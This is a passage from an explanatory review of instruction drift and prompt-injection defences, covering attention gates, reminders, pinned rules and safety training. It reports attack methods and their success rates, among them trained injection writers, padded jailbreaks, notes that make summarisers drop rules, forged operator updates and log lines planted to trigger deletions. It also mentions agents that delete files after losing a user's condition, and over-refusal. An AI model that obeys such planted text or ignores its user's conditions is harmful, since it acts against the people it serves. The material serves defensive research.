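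Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, with 20 pairings of system prompts. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, at settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by the same amount. On average, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repetition did, and it used no extra context. Split-softmax did better in early turns, but repetition did better in later ones, when the original prompt should have faded most. Repetition also brings the prompt closer to the reply, which split-softmax can't do, so distance may have contributed to the later drift. The conversations were short by current standards, and nobody in them tried to defeat the defence.

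### A boost that grows with length

Xiang designed a boost specifically to cancel dilution. It adds

$$b = s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to the score of each prompt token, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far, $P$ is the length of the prompt and $s$ is the strength. If a head spreads its attention evenly, $s = 1$ offsets the prompt's shrinking share.

Xiang included the kind of control that DETAM lacked, giving the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. In the last layer of a trained model with 160 million parameters, the prompt's influence normally faded with an exponent of 0.65. Boosting the prompt at full strength lowered the exponent to 0.25, while boosting the other text lowered it only to 0.53. So the improvement came mostly from attention to the prompt rather than from disturbing the model. But full strength also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model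 predicts text, by 16.1 per cent. Half strength raised it by 2.6 per cent and lowered the exponent to 0.48.

The boost also changed the behaviour of small chat-trained models. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31 per cent without the boost to 94 per cent with it at half strength. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100 per cent.

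As a side effect, the models began to write about the instruction itself. In the larger model, the share of outputs that discussed it in their second half rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Much of this was filler, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In conversations where replies could end naturally, the extra mentions of the instruction appeared mostly in the first reply.

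A boost that grows with length worked about as well as a constant one of the same average size, although it should work better if dilution causes drift. Over eight turns with the larger model, 78 per cent of conversations stayed in French without a boost. At low strength, both boosts raised this to 84 per cent. At a higher strength, the growing boost raised it to 91 per cent and the constant boost to 88 per cent, a difference of one conversation out of the 32 in each condition. Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps whether the boost grows or stays constant.

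This is only weak evidence against dilution. At the higher strength, 0.25, the growing boost adds 0.58 to the score for each tenfold increase in length, so the two boosts were nearly the same in these short conversations. The engineer's condition about deletions would also be a harder test than a rule about French, because a model's own replies reinforce the French rule.

### Gates on untrusted text

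Heads of Security, which Shilov and colleagues published in October 2026, limits how much a model attends to text that might contain an injected instruction. Software labels each token as trusted (the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own writing), untrusted (usually the output of tools) or part of the chat template. For each combination of the reading token's label and the label of the token being read, each attention head learns a number $g$ and adds $\ln \sigma(g)$ to the attention score. The function $\sigma$ turns $g$ into a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the term for the token being read in the softmax formula, so a value near 0 nearly removes that term.

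Llama-3.3-70B needs only 46,080 of these numbers, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. Shilov and colleagues trained them on pairs of responses, teaching the model to prefer the response that follows the user over the one that follows the injection. They used the same data and training objective as SecAlign, the fine-tuning method behind the MetaSecAlign model that failed on full-length papers.

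Unlike neutral text, a gate can change the balance of attention between the user's instruction and the injected one. Suppose a head's gate is 0.1 for the engineer's logs and 1 for her messages. The ratio of attention on her instruction to attention on a line planted in the logs then rises tenfold, however long the logs are. The gate also reduces competition from the harmless log text, but only by a fixed factor, so logs ten times as long would dilute her instruction as much as the original logs did without the gate.

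The main test used RL-Hammer, an attack that trains one language model to write prompt injections against another. The table shows the highest success rate among the trained attackers.

| Model | No defence (%) | SecAlign (%) | Gates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 100 | 82 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

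Some of these attackers trained directly against the gated models. At medium effort, the attacker trained this way learned little because only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts succeeded. An attacker trained on SecAlign did better, which suggests that the low success rates partly reflect how hard it was to start learning against a gated model.

A stronger attack, which used access to the model's internals, eventually got through the gates. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol improve the attack over 50 rounds, specifically against the gated gpt-oss-20b. To succeed on half of the test cases, the attack needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

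The gates preserved most of the models' general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 68.3 to 67.2 per cent and Llama's from 56.3 to 54.8. SecAlign cut the scores to 59.4 and 16.1. On agent tasks without attacks, gated Llama improved from 53.7 to 58.5 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark but fell from 33.7 to 18.3 on AgentDyn. Strict gates also don't suit tasks in which an agent should follow outside instructions, such as an installation guide.

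Letting each head learn its own gates worked better than reducing attention equally in every head. When Shilov and colleagues cut the softmax terms of untrusted text to about a quarter in every head of gpt-oss-20b, injections on AgentDojo still succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time. Cutting them to about a tenth lowered this to 1.5 per cent, but the agent then completed only 50.8 per cent of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6 per cent and obeyed 1.1 per cent of injections. A minority of heads had learned to attend *more* to untrusted text. With only their gates switched on, the model reported 28 per cent of injected emails to the user, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. With all gates on, it reported only 3 per cent, which is a drawback for operators who want warnings about attacks.

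These results show that attention is an effective place to enforce authority, but not that lost attention was the original fault, because the gates also give the model a reliable label for who wrote what, which it lacked before. Gated gpt-oss-20b was better at identifying tool output, and Ye and colleagues' classifiers scored the injected text as less like a user's words. In a jailbreak, where the harmful request and the text around it both come from the user, the gates couldn't favour one over the other.

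Shilov and colleagues' main tests don't vary input length, and the attack runs on Llama were limited to 4,096 tokens. Running the gated models on the full-length papers on which MetaSecAlign failed would show whether the protection holds for long inputs.

### Spreading refusal across more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, changed which heads produce a refusal instead of where they attend. They ranked heads by how strongly their output aligned with the refusal direction, positively or negatively. Switching off the highest-ranked heads sharply increased harmful replies. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a harmful request with all 1,024 heads active but answered it with 50 switched off. Jailbreak prompts also weakened the combined contribution of the top eight heads.

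To fix this, the researchers trained the models further on the models' own responses to 256 harmful instructions, while randomly disabling about half of the attention heads in every layer. Since any head might be disabled, the models have to learn to refuse with many different combinations of heads. The researchers also trained them on ordinary instructions with all heads active, to preserve their other abilities.

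Before this training, four attacks produced harmful replies from Llama-3-8B between 74 and 100 per cent of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 1.3 per cent of the time. Qwen2-7B improved less, with one attack's success rate falling from 100 to 21 per cent. Scores on MMLU fell by at most 1.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 2.5 points in all four models.

The main results compare these models only with the originals. A third group, with the same extra training but no silenced heads, would show how much of the gain came from spreading refusal and how much from more safety training. The results also don't show whether the attack prompts were optimised against the original models or the retrained ones. Prompts optimised against the retrained models would be a harder test.

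Huang and colleagues tested attacks that rely on carefully chosen text rather than length. Extra refusal heads are a good safeguard against an attack that disables a few specific heads. But neutral padding reduces the attention weight on the request in every head that reads the whole input, so all the refusal heads could still fail at once. Training that adds refusal heads would protect against dilution only if some of the new heads scored the request further above the padding than the old ones did, or if weak signals from many heads added up to a refusal.

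## Can safety cues be kept from being buried in the first place?

Few operators can edit a model's attention weights, but all of them control what the model reads. They can repeat a rule near the point where it matters, remove text that competes with it, or store it where a summary can't drop it. Developers can also train models on inputs where rules tend to get lost. Storing rules separately has the strongest evidence of these remedies, but it mainly prevents displacement.

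### Where to put a second copy of a rule

By the softmax formula, a second copy of the engineer's condition would raise its total attention weight from about 4 to 8 per cent in a conversation of 40,300 tokens. This calculation doesn't depend on where the copy is placed, so dilution predicts that two copies side by side will work as well as two far apart.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that all nine models it tested followed a vocabulary rule more often when one copy of the rule came before the sentence to be translated and one after it than when both came before. Translations followed the rule 75.5 per cent of the time with two copies in a row before the sentence, and 86.6 per cent with one at the start of the prompt and one after the sentence. When the prompt told the models to ignore the rule, the same change raised their use of it from 61.9 to 77.8 per cent.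 Presumably, placing an attacker's instruction this way would also make models more likely to follow it.

Repeating the entire prompt also helps, and dilution can't explain that either, because every part keeps the same share of the input. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and clearly lowered it in none. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3 to 97.3 per cent on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help. Leviathan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that a model encodes each token using only the text before it, so it can encode every part of the second copy using the whole prompt.

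Models that reason gain much less from repetition, perhaps because they often restate the request themselves. When models reasoned step by step, Leviathan and colleagues found 5 clear gains, 1 clear loss and 22 results with no clear difference. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score by 3.1 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.7 points with ordinary prompts. These tests all used ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request more often after reading it twice.

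The best place for a rule depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 160 rules at once. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule within a technical document raised compliance from 23 to 42 per cent, though only one of the two models responded to the change. Stating the rule in both places worked less well than stating it only in the better place.

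An instruction's content may affect compliance more than its position does. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) found that compliance ranged from 26 per cent for instructions in a tool's description to 65 per cent for repeated instructions, but that content explained four times as much of the variation as position did.

### Reminders just before the model acts

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether extra tasks make models less likely to follow a formatting rule. The three models followed the rule 86 to 89 per cent of the time with the original prompts, but only 67 to 72 per cent when the prompt added five arithmetic problems. In a second version, which stated the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow it, compliance rose to between 93 and 100 per cent.

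The improvement can't be attributed to the reminder alone, because the second version also left out the writing task that accompanied the arithmetic in the first. The models had less to do and a clearer statement of the rule, which may be why they often did better with the reminder than they had without any arithmetic.

The extra work most reduced compliance with rules that applied only at the end of a reply, such as closing with a set phrase, and hardly affected compliance with bans on certain words. Gamage found the reverse over many turns, as models followed bans less but kept following requirements. Both patterns make sense if models keep following rules that come up repeatedly. A ban on a word applies throughout a reply, and a required phrase reappears in every turn of the history. The engineer's condition neither applies throughout a reply nor reappears in each turn.

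Her software could add the condition just before each deletion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose software inserts a short reminder just before a decision the agent tends to get wrong, instead of repeating the whole system prompt every few turns. In early tests, the agent complied noticeably more often when the reminder arrived as a user message rather than a system message.

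Gamage proposes timing reminders by a model's "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls below 50 per cent. The depth was about 11 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7 for Qwen 3.5. A reminder at that point is too late for a rule about deleting files, because the model already breaks the rule about half the time. But reminders may not have to become more frequent as a session goes on. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

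Rules and reminders can also make a model worse at its main task. With a formatting rule and a reminder, the three models Mittal tested lost 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and 3 to 11 on single arithmetic problems. Mittal also reports that o4-mini fell from 93 to 27 per cent, but the first figure is for one problem without a rule and the second is for three problems with a rule. A reminder that is always present can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, as happened when Fu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 in its system prompt to watch for harmful combinations of information.

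### Removing irrelevant text first

Another approach is to shorten the input before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a model rewrite the input to leave out irrelevant or opinionated material, then called the same model again to answer from the rewritten version alone.

They tested this on LLaMA-2-70B-chat with factual questions that came with the user's opinion about the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.8 to 80.3 per cent, close to the 82.0 per cent the model scored without the opinion. Accuracy also rose, from 51.7 to 61.3 per cent, on arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. Du and colleagues later used the same principle in a test where Mistral copied out the relevant facts before solving a problem.

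A good rewrite of a padded jailbreak would remove almost everything except the harmful request, which most models refuse when little else surrounds it. But a filter that keeps only what the task needs might also drop something important, such as the engineer's condition, just as a compaction summary might. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest keeping the original text next to the rewrite in case something is lost, but this brings back the distracting material.

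Text in the input can also mislead the model that does the filtering. Chen tested this on compaction by adding a long document to the history, with or without a note telling the summariser to leave out the rule. The table shows how often each model then broke the rule. The last column gives the result for the wording of the note that worked best on each model.

| Model | Long document only (%) | Document with the most effective note (%) |
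|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 85 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 65 |

Chen emphasises Claude's rise from 0 to 65 per cent, but the 0 comes from a less effective note. The best note added 25 points compared with the document alone. Choosing the best wording after seeing the results also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on new tasks.

A filter that doesn't use a model can't be manipulated by instructions in the text it filters. Salle and colleagues tested one that keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a placeholder. Agents that used it alongside ordinary summaries reproduced research papers about as well as agents that used summaries alone. Such a filter would leave the engineer's message untouched and eventually clear the logs, but at this setting it would keep all 40,000 tokens of them until newer tool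 output arrived.

### Marking untrusted text and limiting what it can do

Operators can also mark untrusted text, such as a web page or log file, by putting delimiters around it or a special character between its words. They then use the system prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text as data. This works only if the model relies on the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer who wrote a text more from its style than from its tags.

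Marking also can't restore a rule that is no longer in the context. After compaction, Chen tried a prompt based on a marking method called Spotlighting. Models broke the rule in 43 per cent of trials with the prompt and 40 per cent without it. This result provides little evidence about how well marking works against prompt injection, its intended purpose.

Checking untrusted text in a separate call can work better than warning the model about it. In a study of automatic grading, Li and colleagues compared defensive instructions with PIGuard, a model that looks for injections in each student's answer. Averaged over five grading models, handwritten demands for a higher mark succeeded 46 per cent of the time with the instructions and 8 per cent with PIGuard. Injections containing invented examples of answers receiving full marks succeeded 65 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. These figures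 overstate PIGuard's benefit because they are based on the assumption that the system gives every flagged answer the mark it would have earned without the injection. The answers were also short, and an operator might have to check longer text, such as the engineer's logs, in pieces.

Isolation goes further by keeping the untrusted text away from any model that can act. In the engineer's case, a reader model with no tools would go through the logs and return only a list of folders and their sizes. Software would check that the reply had this form and pass it to the agent that can delete files. A planted instruction to send a password file would reach only the reader, which can't send anything. The instruction might still cause the reader to list a wrong folder.

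Software can also restrict the action itself. If the deletion tool runs only after the engineer clicks to approve, her files are safe even when the agent has lost track of her condition. Neither design depends on the model paying attention, because each limits what the text can cause. *The Compliance Gap* mentions a tool called ContextCov, which applies the same idea to other rules by turning written instructions for agents into executable checks.

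These restrictions work for actions that software can recognise. They do little for a chatbot, because its harmful output is the reply itself. They also make an agent less flexible, since one that never reads the logs can't change its plan when the logs contain something unexpected.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Software can protect a rule from compaction by storing it separately and putting it back afterwards. Chen calls this constraint pinning. In the main tests, pinning stopped all seven models from breaking rules after compaction. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. With it, they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned only outside recipients. They completed 90 per cent when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

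Models broke the pinned rule in 17 per cent of trials when a recent message was disguised as a policy update from the operator. A label saying that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a channel outside the text the model reads, because an attacker can imitate anything inside it.

Pinning also requires identifying which rules to pin. Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any rule to a list. After compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules, while the summaries alone kept 1 to 12 per cent. Asking the summariser to preserve the rules helped less, and in chat histories it still kept fewer than 40 per cent.

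With the list attached, a model chose the answer that followed the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent without the list. The model had only two answers to choose from, so 54 per cent is close to chance. Working as an agent is a harder test, and in the inbox experiment restating the rule did not stop every deletion.

Because the small model reads only the user's messages, a line planted in the logs can't add a rule to the list, but the model would also miss a rule that the agent had loaded from a memory file. The list also needs a way to drop rules that the user has withdrawn.

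### Training on long inputs and system prompts

Safety training on long inputs helps, but less of the gain than one might expect comes from the length of the inputs. Huang, Liu and colleagues, who built the LongSafety training set, also trained models on the same questions and responses with the long documents removed. In the comparison below, every training mix included the same amount of ordinary long-input data. The scores show how often a model picked the safe answer from four options after up to 32,000 tokens of text.

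| Safety data used in training | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF, a general collection of short examples | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| LongSafety without the long documents | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The short versions produced more than 60 per cent of the gain in both models. The subjects of the examples therefore seem to have mattered more than their length, though length added 4 to 5 points. After training on LongSafety alone, Qwen's score on inputs of 128,000 tokens, four times as long as the longest it had trained on, rose from 49.6 to 64.6 per cent. Llama's rose only from 49.3 to 50.7. Picking a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one. The main results also don't include a test of whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

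A second kind of training teaches models to follow their system prompts. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from scores. A judge model gave each response two scores between 0 and 1, $r_{\text{sys}}$ for following the system prompt and $r_{\text{user}}$ for being useful to the user. The goal was to

$$\text{maximise } E[r_{\text{user}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[r_{\text{sys}}] \ge \tau,$$

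where $E$ is the average over responses and the threshold $\tau$ was 0.7. During training, a weight $\lambda$ controls how much following the system prompt counts. After each step it changes to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - \tau)\bigr),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the latest average score and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The weight rises while the model falls short of 0.7 and drops once it does better, so that training can turn back to usefulness.

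On prompts where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, Qwen3-8B's compliance score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and its usefulness score from 0.27 to 0.72. Rewarding only compliance raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance score to 0.85 but lowered its usefulness score from 0.35 to 0.21. An average of 0.7 is still far too low for a rule that must hold every time, like the engineer's.

As compliance improved, the system prompt's share of attention in the heads that the researchers selected rose only from 82.2 to 82.7 per cent. They also tested split-softmax, the attention boost from the study of instruction drift, and it left average compliance on the conflicting prompts almost unchanged across the five models. Lost attention was apparently not the main reason these models disobeyed their system prompts. But the tests didn't lengthen the inputs, so dilution was unlikely to have much effect.

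HIPO also produced much less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good responses. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B with a safety-oriented system prompt.

| Further training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| HIPO | 22.6 | 8.6 |

The comparison covers one small model. On two other sets of harmful requests, fine-tuning lowered attack success about as much as HIPO did. The fine-tuning examples also taught the model to follow system prompts in general, so the comparison doesn't directly test extra refusal training.

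### The file-deletion agent

The engineer would need several of these remedies, because her agent can fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The logs dilute her condition | A reminder just before each deletion | The agent deletes the folder despite the reminder |
| Disk warnings and clean-up records distract the agent | A separate reader that returns only folder names and sizes | The reader lists the wrong folders |
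| A summary leaves out her condition | Pinning the condition | The summary has changed the task to deleting files |
| A planted line tells the agent to delete a folder | A separate reader, plus her approval in software | She approves the deletion without looking |

An approval step would stop an unapproved deletion in all four cases, but it would interrupt her constantly if the agent had hundreds of files to remove. It would also cover only the actions its programmer thought of, so an agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one. A pinned condition is better here, because the agent can apply its meaning to cases nobody listed.

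More refusal training would do little to help this user. It teaches a model to decline requests that are harmful in almost any setting, but she asked the agent to delete old files. A particular deletion is acceptable only if she has approved it, and the agent can learn that only from the session. Training it to be more reluctant to delete files would make it worse at freeing up space, and it could still delete the wrong folder once it lost track of the need for her approval.
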